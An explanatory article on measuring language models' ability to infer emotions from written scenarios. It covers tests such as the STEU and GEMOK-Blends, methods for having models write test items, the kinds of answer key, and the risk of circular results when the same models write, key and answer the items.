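# Testing emotion recognition with scenarios written by a language model, and the risk of circular results

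## Testing emotion recognition with written scenarios

Researchers often test whether a language model can recognise emotions by giving it a short written description of a situation and asking what the person in it feels. In a typical example, from a psychological test for adults, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker has to choose what Alfonso is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the natural choice, although the description never mentions it, but joy is also plausible.

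Psychologists used to write the scenarios by hand. Increasingly, researchers have a language model write them, then test the same model or another one on them. This method is cheap and supplies new scenarios on demand. But a model may score highly because it is good at working out what people feel, or simply because it shares the habits of the model that wrote the test.

A scenario is a description of a situation, such as Alfonso's. The key is the answer that the test counts as correct. An item is a scenario together with its question, its answer options (if there are any) and its key. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule, which researchers give to many models to compare them. In the simplest case, the score is the share of items on which the answer matches the key, so a test-taker who answers correctly loses points when the key is wrong.

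### How a language model answers

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word is for any stretch of text. (The units are actually tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) Developers train the program on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually came next. Further training produces systems that follow instructions, such as ChatGPT or Claude. To write an answer, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

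A researcher can get a language model's answer to the Alfonso item in several ways. The usual one is to supply the scenario and the lettered options and ask for a letter. Alternatively, the researcher can supply the text up to "Alfonso is most likely to feel" and read off the probabilities of the five emotion words. Suppose relief gets 0.60, joy gets 0.25 and the other three share the rest. The researcher then counts relief as the answer because it has the highest probability. The probabilities also show how close the other options were, which a letter alone would not show, but not every company that sells access to a model makes them available. Finally, the model can answer in its own words, but then someone has to decide whether a phrase like "a weight off his shoulders" counts as relief.

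A language model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same item. To account for this, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave each test to each model ten times and averaged the results. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, set the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero.

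### Inferring a feeling from a situation

Here, "emotion recognition" means inferring emotions from written situations, not from faces or voices. In psychology, the term usually refers to reading nonverbal cues such as faces and voices. *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* (Mortillaro and Schlegel, 2023) uses it that way, and uses "emotion understanding" for reasoning about an emotion's causes and effects. Gandhi and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI. Labelling the expression on a face is a perception task, because the label has to come from the picture alone. Working out how a rejected college applicant feels also requires some idea of what the applicant wanted. People who test language models tend to call both tasks "emotion recognition".

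Recognising an emotion that a writer openly expresses is a different task from inferring one from a situation. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) built CHIARO, a benchmark of 1,000 sentences, each describing one event that pleases one person and upsets another. They kept about seventy emotion words and stock signs of emotion, such as smiles and frowns, out of the sentences. They tested a small model that other developers had trained to label the emotion in online comments. Its macro-F1 was 79.6 on such comments and 29.0 on CHIARO. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100, averages over the emotions and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) The model's skill at recognising expressed emotion clearly did not carry over to CHIARO, but some of the fall, perhaps most, comes from having to match the right feeling to the right person, so it does not cleanly measure how much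 harder inference is.

Most of these tests are based on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion follows from how a person evaluates an event, and not from the event alone. The person judges, for example, whether the event suits their goals, whether somebody caused it, and whether they could control it. In Mortillaro and Schlegel's example, an angry person finds an event unpleasant, sees that it blocks a goal, thinks someone is probably to blame, and feels able to cope. Gandhi and colleagues imagine Amy, a student who wants to go to the local state college while her parents prefer a private one. A rejection from the state college disappoints her, but it would not trouble a student who had hoped for the private college. Their simplest scheme combines two appraisals, whether the outcome suits Amy's goals and whether she thinks she had control over it. An outcome that suits her goals should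 make her joyful if she thinks she had control and grateful if she thinks she had none. An unwelcome outcome should make her frustrated if she thinks she had control and disappointed if she thinks she had none.

Appraisal theory appeals to test-makers because they can choose a set of appraisals, write a situation that contains them, and use the theory to determine the correct answer. Ordinary readers might give a different answer.

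### Two tests made for people

The Alfonso item comes from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), which the psychologists Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published in 2008. The test has 42 short items. In 36, test-takers choose one of five emotion words, and in the other six, they are given an emotion and choose the event most likely to have caused it. According to *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2019), a third of the items are set at work, a third in private life, and a third have almost no context. The contextless version of the Alfonso item, for instance, concerns an unwanted situation that becomes less likely or stops.

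The answer key is based on psychologist Ira Roseman's appraisal theory, which derives 17 emotions from combinations of seven appraisals. Two items show how fine the distinctions can be. In one, Xavier completes a difficult task on time and under budget. *How do emotionally intelligent individuals react to other people's emotions?* gives the correct answer as pride, for a version with the name changed. In the other, Kevin learns unexpectedly that he will be promoted. Pride is again an option, but the correct answer is joy, according to Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *The Personalization Trap*. This is probably because Xavier brought about the good outcome himself, whereas the scenario presents Kevin's promotion as something that happens to him. People who get promoted have often earned it, so a reader who assumes that Kevin did may choose pride and lose the point.

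The answer key for the STEU comes from a theory. When MacCann designed the test, most tests of emotional ability scored an answer by how many people in a reference group agreed with it. MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, argued that this way of scoring could itself distort how the tests relate to one another and to intelligence, and that a fixed standard makes it clearer what a score means. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, object that not everyone accepts any one theory, and that if the theory fits the evidence imperfectly, some good answers will be marked wrong.

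The other human test often used in this work is the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test – Blends (GEMOK-Blends). Its 20 scenarios are much longer, at roughly 100 to 140 words, and each portrays two emotions that mix or follow one another. The test-taker chooses among five pairs of emotion words. In one item, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like singing and dancing, she laughs with her friends, her heart beats faster when her favourite song starts, and she wishes the moment could last forever. The options include "joy and pride" and "pleasure and interest". The clues deliberately cover appraisals, feelings, urges to act, outward expression and bodily reactions. Schlegel and Scherer (2018), in *The nomological network of emotion knowledge and emotion understanding in adults*, based the scoring on a theory of how these components fit together and on large cross-cultural studies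 of which features go with which emotion. Those studies concerned emotions in general, not the test's specific scenarios.

### Why models began to write the items

The most pressing reason is contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. All 42 STEU items are online, with the correct answers in bold, in a supplement headed *ASSESSING EI*. A model trained on that page could score well by recalling the answers.

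It is unclear how far language models have memorised emotion tests, because the measurements come from other fields. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values and morals. When the most informative word of an item was blanked out, the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models could also nearly always identify which trait an item measured, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation, since anyone who knows what extraversion means can do it without having seen the questionnaire. When the models were given only the questionnaire's name and an item number, the average model's version of the item was no closer to the original than a plain definition of the trait was, though GPT-5's was a good deal closer. The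 evidence of memorisation is therefore strong for the best models but patchy for the rest.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a rougher estimate for factual knowledge. It reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, that found 13.8% of them together with their answers. Questions found on the web may not be in a model's training data, and neither study looked at the STEU, so it is reasonable to suspect that models have memorised the STEU, but this has not been shown. Scenarios written after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, so using them rules out literal recall without the need to measure it.

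Old tests also saturate, which means that scores crowd so close to the top that they no longer separate one model from another. Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests of emotional ability around the turn of 2025. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people who took the tests when they were first tried out. On the STEU, the models scored 78% and people 60%, and on GEMOK-Blends the models scored 85% and people 67%. Later in 2025, Fang and colleagues reported 90.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a shortened STEU, or 30 of 33 items right. If one or two of the three items it missed have a debatable key, a better model might not score any higher. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) describes nine newer models, including GPT-5, as solid at recognising emotions but less dependable when they have to handle a conversation.

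New items can make a test hard enough that models again have room to improve. On CHIARO, the best of seven models scored 67.3, while the two people who labelled the sentences scored 93.0. The human score is somewhat inflated, because Bommana and colleagues scored each labeller against a key that the same two labellers had agreed on.

Developing a test by hand also takes a lot of work. For the revised version of one widely used test of emotional intelligence, Mayer and colleagues prepared 159 items. They gave eight psychologists with doctorates a manual of 12 to 22 pages for each of four areas, had them argue over the disputed answers, and tried the test on 523 people and then on 3,000 more. Schlegel and colleagues aimed to generate each new test with a single ChatGPT-4 prompt, after some rounds of refining the wording. This saves the work of writing the items, but they said the tests still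 need trials with people to remove items that are too easy or too hard.

A language model can also write scenarios that differ in only one factor, which is tedious to do by hand. Gandhi and colleagues had a language model fill in a template with a background story, two opposite versions of each of two appraisals, and two outcomes, which combine into eight scenarios per story. A researcher can then change Amy's preference while keeping her application, the college's decision and her sense of control the same. If the tested model's answer does not change, the researcher knows that it did not account for her preference. The Alfonso and Kevin items differ in too many ways for this kind of comparison.

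### Who does what

A study of this kind involves up to four jobs: writing the scenarios, setting the answer key, answering, and, if the answers are in free text, judging whether they match the key. A language model can do any of them. The writer model writes the scenarios, the tested model is the one whose ability is being measured, and a judge model scores free-text answers. The studies described so far needed no judge because they used fixed options, which can be compared directly with the key. They divided the other three jobs quite differently.

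| Study | Writing | Keying | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU, as used by Schlegel and colleagues | Psychologists | Psychologists, from appraisal theory | Six models |
| New tests by Schlegel and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 | 467 people |
| Gandhi and colleagues | A language model, filling a template | The majority of human participants | Three models |
| CHIARO, by Bommana and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Two people | Seven models |

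GPT-5.5 scored highest in CHIARO, and it comes from the same developer as the writer model, GPT-5.2. Its lead over the runner-up, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, was 0.4 points, which is far too small to interpret, and people had set the answer key. Suppose instead that GPT-5.2 had also set the key and the lead had been ten points. GPT-5.5 might then be better at working out what people feel. Or the result might be circular, with GPT-5.5 doing well because it associates the same behavior with relief or embarrassment as GPT-5.2 does. The score would be the same in both cases, so it is unclear what a score means when models do several of the four jobs.

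## How a language model is made to write the scenarios

Researchers control how much they leave to the writer model through the prompt, which is the text the model responds to. They can let the model choose the emotions, give it an emotion word, show it an existing test, or have it fill the gaps in a story they have planned.

Researchers used models to write tests for other models before applying the idea to emotion. Gandhi and colleagues describe their method as an extension of such work, including *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* by Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022).

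### Asking for emotional sentences

The least specific request names no emotion at all. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, for 5,000 sentences with emotions as diverse as possible. The sentences could contain emotion words or not. A request like this might produce the following (an invented example, like the other indented ones in this section):

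> The last bus pulled away just as Tomas reached the stop.

This sentence has no answer key, because nobody specified an emotion. Tomas might be frustrated, disappointed or worried about getting home. Okawa and colleagues did not need a key because they wanted to know which emotion words other models treat as related, not whether the models were right. Someone has to label the sentences before they can be used as a test.

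Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding*, built a benchmark of 4,731 scenarios with a more guided version of this method. They gave GPT-4o entries from a database that links emotional events to feelings, bodily symptoms and facial expressions, and had it write a scenario around them. Three English instructors then read every scenario and answered yes or no for each of eight emotions, and the majority answer became the answer key. In one scenario, Pamela finds an old photo of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat and her palms become clammy, but then she chuckles and sends him the picture. The key for this scenario is joy, surprise and trust.

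When people label the sentences, the model that wrote them doesn't determine the correct answers, but it still influences which emotions appear and how often. Okawa and colleagues point out that a model with a poor understanding of surprise may write few sentences that express it. A test made from those sentences would reveal little about how well a system recognizes surprise, however carefully people labelled them.

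### Starting from an emotion word

Researchers can get a key along with the scenario by giving the model an emotion word and asking for a scenario that conveys the emotion without using the word. For "embarrassment", the model might write:

> Halfway through the meeting, Ines saw that her microphone was on and had been on during her call to the clinic. She looked down at her notes until everyone had left.

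The researchers show this scenario to the tested model and count "embarrassment" as the correct answer because they told the writer model to portray that emotion. This kind of answer key is the intended label.

Okawa and colleagues made a second set of scenarios this way. They asked GPT-4o for 20 descriptions of at least four sentences for each of 135 emotion words, or 2,700 descriptions in all. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used the method on a much larger scale at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. They wanted to find out how Claude represents emotions internally, not to test whether it recognises them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*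 (2026) includes the prompt used for a repeat of that study. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and allows the model to convey the emotion only through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings.

Small models often break this rule. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) analysed stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote for another repeat of the Anthropic study. Of its 1,300 texts, 493 were unusable, nearly always because they named an emotion.

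Even the stories that followed the rule contained other words that indicated the emotion. Barenholtz used word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur near each other in ordinary text. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story discards their order and most of the information about what happens to whom. Barenholtz compared each story's average with the averages for other stories about 12 emotions. This identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, depending on the set of vectors, compared with 8% for random guessing. Comparing each story's average with only the vectors for the emotion words, without using other stories, was still right 28% to 33% of the time.

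A tested model could therefore earn part of its score by recognizing the vocabulary that goes with an emotion, without working out what the event means to the person. Human writing has the same weakness. When Barenholtz applied the method to Reddit comments and removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, the method still worked almost as well.

A writer model also tends to reuse the same gestures for an emotion. Two of the five sample stories about nervousness that Sofroniew and colleagues published have a character who keeps wiping their palms on their jeans, and two of the five about surprise have a character whose jaw goes slack. A tested model that produces the same gestures for the same emotions would easily identify the emotions in these stories.

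### Starting from existing test items

Researchers can also give the writer model an existing test with its answers and ask for more items of the same kind. After reading the item about Alfonso's supervisor, whose key is relief, a model might write:

> The neighbour who practises the drums every night tells Dara that he is moving out. Dara is most likely to feel: (a) pride, (b) relief, (c) guilt, (d) hope, (e) sadness. Key: relief.

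Here the model has supplied the situation, the wrong options and the key.

Schlegel and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to create new versions of five tests: the STEU, GEMOK-Blends and three tests on managing one's own or other people's emotions. They first had it answer each test, then gave it the right answers to the items it had missed. On the STEU it averaged 72%, so they probably corrected about a dozen of its 42 answers. Then, with one prompt per test, they asked it to write new items based on the ones it had just answered and to define the correct answers. They revised each prompt until the new items met the same formal requirements as the old ones, such as covering the same emotions, though an item that met them could still have a wrong answer key.

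This gave them 105 new scenarios. To check that ChatGPT-4 had not simply reworded the old ones, they showed 434 people pairs of one old and one new scenario, without the answer options. The raters scored the pairs from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar), and each of the 3,174 pairs received six to eight ratings. Each rater also saw three pairs that were paraphrases, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not give all three a 6 or a 7.

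For each new scenario, Schlegel and colleagues took the highest average similarity rating it received with any original. This was 5 or more for 13 of the 105 scenarios, or 12%. The highest of 20 or more averages will sometimes be high by chance, so the figure probably overstates the overlap a little. One of the 13 concerns Karen, who is lonely after her favourite coworker moves to another branch. Raters gave it 6.4 for similarity to an original about two people who shared an office until one changed jobs. In another, Chris feels "a wave of contentment" as he looks at an artwork he has spent weeks perfecting. Raters gave it 6.5 for similarity to an abstract original in which a person reaches a goal by their own actions. The Chris scenario also names a feeling, which leaves the test-taker less to infer.

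The study gives good evidence that ChatGPT-4 did not copy situations. The evidence that the model went beyond the emotional patterns in its examples is weaker, because the raters' instructions defined "very similar" scenarios as almost identical situations in different words. Raters would probably give the scenarios about the drummer and Alfonso's supervisor a low similarity score, since a noisy neighbour and an unpleasant boss have little in common on the surface. Yet in both scenarios somebody unpleasant goes away, and the correct answer is relief.

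In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note that models generating data often have difficulty going beyond the examples they are given. To address this, they have experts fill in a form that becomes part of the prompt and covers who will use the system, what ability the test should measure, what every item must contain and what should vary. They tried this on a test of chatbots for school social workers, not a test of emotion recognition. The social workers who reviewed the items found them more realistic than items generated from a two-sentence description and some examples.

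### Filling in a template

Gandhi and colleagues' template, in which two appraisals and an outcome determine the emotion, left much less to the writer model. For the college story, the model wrote one background sentence about Amy and three pairs of alternatives:

- Amy wants to go to the state college and not the private one, or the reverse.
- She thinks that she can influence the decision, or that admission is mostly random.
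- The state college accepts her and the private one rejects her, or the reverse.

Appraisal theory supplies the emotion for each of the eight combinations:

| Amy wants | College that accepts her | Does she think she has influence? | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | State | Yes | Joyful |
| State | State | No | Grateful |
| State | Private | Yes | Frustrated |
| State | Private | No | Disappointed |
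| Private | Private | Yes | Joyful |
| Private | Private | No | Grateful |
| Private | State | Yes | Frustrated |
| Private | State | No | Disappointed |

The two sentences about what Amy wants contain the same words in a different order, and so do the two outcomes. Averaged word vectors would therefore be identical for the first and third rows, even though Amy is joyful in one and frustrated in the other. To tell the rows apart, a tested model has to compare what she wanted with what she got.

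The writer model never has to infer an emotion. It can write that Amy thinks admission is mostly random without any idea of how she will feel about the result. The drawback is that the scenarios spell out the appraisals, whereas a reader of the Alfonso item has to work out that the supervisor's departure is welcome. The same template could produce this:

> Lena works in a bakery and is waiting for next month's schedule. She wants the morning shift and not the evening shift. She thinks that the manager assigns shifts at random. She gets the evening shift.

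By the theory, Lena is disappointed.

Gandhi and colleagues used ten background stories for these two appraisals and ten more for another pair, whether the outcome is safe and whether the person expected it. In the second set, for example, an outcome that is neither safe nor expected should leave the person devastated. Each story has eight scenarios, and each scenario yields four items, because the researchers can hide the outcome, either appraisal or the emotion and ask the test-taker to infer it. The 20 stories therefore yield 640 items, and a second version of each, with a picture of the person's facial expression, brings the total to 1,280. The test-taker has to infer the emotion in only a quarter of these, and half of those include a face, so 160 items test whether the test-taker can infer an emotion from text alone.

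The theory does not always give a clear correct answer. When Amy gets an unwelcome outcome that she thought she could influence, Gandhi and colleagues label her emotion "frustrated" in their list but "disappointed" in their worked example. They ended up scoring the models against the answers that most human participants chose.

A simpler template specifies only whether things turn out well or badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday situations and give each a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, without using emotion words. They used the resulting 480 descriptions to study how models produce emotional text. In a recognition test, the answer key could label these outcomes "good" or "bad" but could not name a specific emotion, since a bad outcome can make a person angry, afraid or sad.

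### Where the writer model's view of emotion enters

Here, a writer model's "view" of an emotion means the situations, gestures and phrases it tends to produce for that emotion, and the emotion words it tends to choose for a situation. The methods differ in how much of this view ends up in the test.

| Method | Writer model's view in the scenario | Writer model's view in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | High: the model chooses the emotions and the situations | None: people or another model must add the key |
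| Emotion word | High: the model chooses what fits the word | Indirect: the word is a correct key only if the scenario fits it |
| Existing items | Fairly high, but the examples guide the model | High: the model chooses the correct answer |
| Template | Low: the model supplies goals, beliefs and outcomes | None, if theory or people supply the key |

The intended label is the easiest to misjudge because the researchers choose the word, but whether it fits the scenario depends on the writer model. Suppose the model's scenario for "surprise" reads more like fear, a possibility that Okawa and colleagues raise about their own scenarios. The answer key is still "surprise", so a tested model loses the point if it answers "fear", as most readers would, and gains it if it shares the writer model's odd idea of surprise.

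Reading the scenarios catches some of these errors, but large sets are impractical to read in full. Sofroniew and colleagues inspected ten stories for each of thirty emotions, or 300 out of about 205,000. They describe the stories as reflecting "what the model views as being related to the emotion". This suited their study of Claude's own associations, but it is a weakness in a test of emotion recognition.

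When the model works from existing items, it also writes the wrong options, so it determines how debatable the key is. If the drummer item offered joy instead of pride, more people would get it wrong, and some of them could fairly dispute the key. The human-written examples should make the new keys more consistent with the theory behind the original test, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that a new key follows from that theory.

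A template still contains some of the writer model's view, because the model chooses what people want and what would make them feel in control or safe. But these choices are much easier to check. Gandhi and colleagues' 640 text-only items come from about 140 short pieces of text (seven per story), which one person could read in an afternoon.

### Prompt wording and temperature

Researchers can also reduce the writer model's influence by giving it more detailed instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models*, measured how much this helps. A situational judgment test describes a situation and asks the test-taker to choose among possible reactions. Their test measured self-consciousness, a personality trait, rather than emotion recognition. GPT-4 wrote seven items for each combination of prompt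 and temperature, and seven doctoral students in psychology rated them.

The main score reflects how many raters thought a situation was necessary for revealing the trait. If *n* of *N* raters think so, the score is (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2), which runs from −1 when nobody does to 1 when everybody does. Li and colleagues treated an average of 0.70 across items as acceptable. A basic prompt, with examples and a format but no detailed explanation of the trait, scored 0.14. A second prompt added a precise definition, typical behaviours, more exact instructions and a request to reason step by step, among other things, and scored 0.67. A third, with clearer instructions and better examples, scored 0.76. Only the difference between the first and third prompts was statistically significant. Because each new prompt changed several things, it is unclear which change helped.

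Temperature had no clear effect. Settings of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 scored 0.55, 0.51, 0.71 and 0.71, and none of the differences was significant. Li and colleagues recommend 1.0, but the evidence for it is weak. Across the temperatures, an average of 5.3 to 5.9 of the seven raters judged an item suitable overall. When the researchers reused the same prompt at 1.0 ten days later, the average rose from 5.7 to 6.6, a larger change than any between temperatures.

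Both the basic prompt and the highest temperature led to mistakes in the key. Each item should have had two options that indicate high self-consciousness and two that indicate low. One item written at a temperature of 1.1 had three high options, and one written with the basic prompt had three low ones.

If these findings carry over to emotion, it is probably worth adding a definition to the prompt. Okawa and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the emotion words, so what counted as "surprise" depended on the model. A researcher could specify that the event must be unexpected but not threatening. That would make fear-like scenarios less likely and give a human reader a definition to check each scenario against.

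## What makes an emotion label the right answer

Anyone can check the answer to a sum. A scenario about somebody's feelings often has several defensible answers, so the people who build a test have to decide whose answer counts. Consider this invented scenario:

> The branch where Marta has worked for eleven years is closing, as everyone there has expected since spring. She signs the papers, carries her plant to the car and lets out a long breath.

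Researchers use five kinds of key, and each could give a different answer here:

| Key | Where it comes from | Possible answer for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Intended label | The emotion that the researchers told the writer model to portray | Relief |
| Theory label | A rule that links appraisals to emotions | Resignation |
| Expert label | Psychologists who read the scenario and settle on an answer | Sadness and relief |
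| Majority label | The most common answer among ordinary readers | Sadness |
| Reported feeling | The person who lived through the event | Guilt |

The long breath may be there because the researchers asked for a scenario about relief. In one of the schemes that Gandhi and colleagues used, an outcome that is unsafe but expected leaves a person resigned, which fits a job loss that Marta saw coming. Psychologists might consider both the loss and the breath, and choose two emotions. Most other readers would probably think of the lost job and choose sadness. If Marta were real, she might say she felt guilty because the company had offered a new post to her but not to her colleagues, which no reader could work out from the scenario.

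A model that answers "sadness" is right under the majority label and wrong, or at best half right, under every other key.

When a person writes the scenario, the intended label usually matches the feeling they report. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) describes a human version of the emotion-word method, in which people were given one of seven emotions and described an event where they had felt it. Other people then read the descriptions without the emotion word and chose the emotion the author had most likely felt. Even if a description was unclear, its author had still felt a particular emotion. A writer model has no such event to remember, so its intended label records only which emotion it was told to write about.

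### When the theory and the readers disagree

Gandhi and colleagues gave every item a theory label before anyone had answered it. They then collected about 20 answers per item from a total of 567 native English speakers. To measure agreement, they compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other people who saw the item. The emotion items had four options, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

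On the emotion items about safety and expectedness, people agreed with one another 69.38% of the time, but the theory's label matched their answers only 41.49% of the time. Under the theory, a person who unexpectedly turns out to be safe is "surprised", and one who expected to be safe is "relieved". Many readers would probably call the first person relieved too, which may explain the gap.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore dropped the theory label and scored the models against the majority label. If they had kept the theory label, a test-taker who answered like a typical participant would have failed more than half of these items. The mismatch between the two labels is only weak evidence against appraisal theory, because a rule with two yes-or-no appraisals is a very coarse version of it. Gandhi and colleagues cite a review that lists 47 appraisals.

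They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from 2023 and 2024. On the emotion items about goals and control, Claude matched the majority label 62.31% of the time, compared with 63.97% for people. The models generally did worse on the emotion items about safety and expectedness, even though people agreed with one another more on those.

Other items gave the emotion and asked for something else, with two options each. Claude scored 89.20% and people 76.10% at inferring which outcome had occurred in the safety and expectedness stories. Claude also scored higher than people at inferring whether the person felt in control (86.75% to 72.79%), but lower at inferring whether they felt safe (60.93% to 70.31%). Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average.

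### How a model can match the majority more often than people do

When the correct label is the one most readers chose, a model can score higher than the average reader by never giving a minority answer, even if it detects nothing that people missed. Suppose that 60% of readers say Marta is sad, 20% say relieved and 20% say resigned. A randomly chosen reader matches the majority label 60% of the time, while a model that always answers "sadness" matches it every time.

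The result changes if the key is one randomly chosen reader's answer. Inoshita (2026) explains the difference in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. Let *p*(*y*) be the share of people who give answer *y*. The lowest error rate any model can expect is 1 − max *p*(*y*), or 0.4 for Marta, which it reaches by always giving the most common answer. Against the majority label, the same strategy scores 100%. Two randomly chosen readers agree only 44% of the time (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²). A model can therefore score higher than the rate at which people agree, although researchers often treat that rate as an upper limit.

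So Claude's 89.20% on outcomes is not evidence that it understood the characters better than people did. Its 62.31% on emotions is also less impressive than its closeness to the human 63.97% suggests, because a model that had learned what people typically answer could have scored 100%.

### The observer's answer and the person's own

The majority label records how observers interpret an event, and observers can be wrong about what a real person felt. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) gives the example of someone who wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers took this as sad, but the writer had felt proud. The two interpretations rest on different appraisals of whether the writer had control over the situation, with sadness implying no control and pride implying control. In an example from *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*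 (2020), a writer's mother offered them curry. Most annotators rated the event as pleasant, but the writer had meant it as an example of disgust.

Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, examined whether GPT-4's judgments were closer to those of observers or to those of the people who had the feelings. They began with 200 scenarios that other researchers had written by hand for a brain study. Each scenario portrayed one of 20 emotions in a fairly stereotyped way, and the intended label counted as the correct answer. People had chosen the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

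GPT-4 rated the appraisals in each scenario, such as how pleasant the event was, and a separate program learned to predict the intended emotion from the ratings. The program was right 99.7% of the time with GPT-4's ratings and 56.6% of the time with people's. This comparison probably overstates GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 rated each scenario eight times at a temperature of zero, so the eight sets of ratings were presumably almost identical. If they were split between the program's training and test data, the program could have recognised the scenario instead of the emotion. A more reliable result is that GPT-4's average ratings were close to people's on most appraisals, with a correlation of 0.945 for pleasantness.

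Tak and Gratch's other study used real events. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) describes the source, a collection of 6,600 events labelled with emotions and appraisals by the people who lived through them. For 1,200 of the events, five readers also guessed what the writer had felt. The study therefore had two human answer keys for the same text, the writers' own labels and the readers' guesses.

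GPT-4's emotion labels agreed more with the readers' majority label than with the author's own label, and they matched the authors' labels about as well as the readers' majority did. GPT-4 was also closer to the average reader than to the author on 20 of the 21 appraisals. For how sudden the event was, its agreement was 0.766 with the average reader and 0.549 with the author, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. We should expect some of this gap from any competent rater, because averaging five readers' ratings cancels out their individual quirks, while each author gives only one rating.

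GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later work also found that writers' feelings are hard to recover from text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared people's labels for their own posts with labels from six human readers and five language models. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions. Both probably did poorly because many posts do not contain enough information to identify what the writer felt.

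*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses people's reported feelings as the correct answers. Eleven adults in the United States held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, family and hobbies. They could tag any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words, and these tags became the answer key. The participants wrote their own messages, and the chatbots wrote only the replies.

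Eleven models from several developers then tried to predict the tags. GPT-5.5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.141 out of a possible 1. Ten of the eleven scored between 0.133 and 0.141, so this measure barely separates them.

These scores are low, but three people who tried the same task on seven of the conversations did not do much better, scoring between 0.168 and 0.192. One reason is the choice of emotion words, which come from a standard mood questionnaire and include "jittery", "strong" and "attentive", but not "sad", "angry" or "happy". A sad participant had to choose a word like "distressed" or "upset", and the model had to predict which. With partial credit for similar emotions, the best model scored 0.278.

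A person's own report is also an imperfect answer key. One of the three people had, by chance, been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person reproduced about 80% of their earlier yes-or-no judgments about what they had wanted from the chatbot, and gave different ratings of how well it had met their needs. This is only one person and one conversation, but it fits Tak and Gratch's general concern that people may not accurately remember what they felt in the distant past.

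### Expert labels and hidden emotions

Experts can set an answer key for scenarios in which no real person felt anything, and they can consider subtleties that a quick reader would miss. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* takes this approach in FACET, a test with 480 items in Chinese and English. The abstract describes the items as "expert-crafted", but language models wrote the first drafts. Psychologists designed templates, and OpenAI's o3 used them to draft a small set of items. The psychologists rewrote these into 228 examples, from which Claude Sonnet 4 generated more than 800 candidates. The psychologists then selected and revised the final items and checked the answer keys.

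Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the nine tested models, but it had no obvious advantage. On the 60 items that ask how a person in a situation will feel, it came first in Chinese with 56.67%, ahead of GPT-5 by less than one item. In English, GPT-5 scored higher, with 55.00% to Claude Sonnet 4's 51.39%.

Two other sets of 60 items compare apparent and hidden emotions. In one item with an apparent emotion, a newcomer to a big city describes how colleagues stop talking when they approach, and the key is loneliness. In one with a hidden emotion, Mary has discovered that her husband deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks on how happily the two are chatting and asks if he would like her to keep out of the way. Her words are polite, but the key is dissatisfaction and anger.

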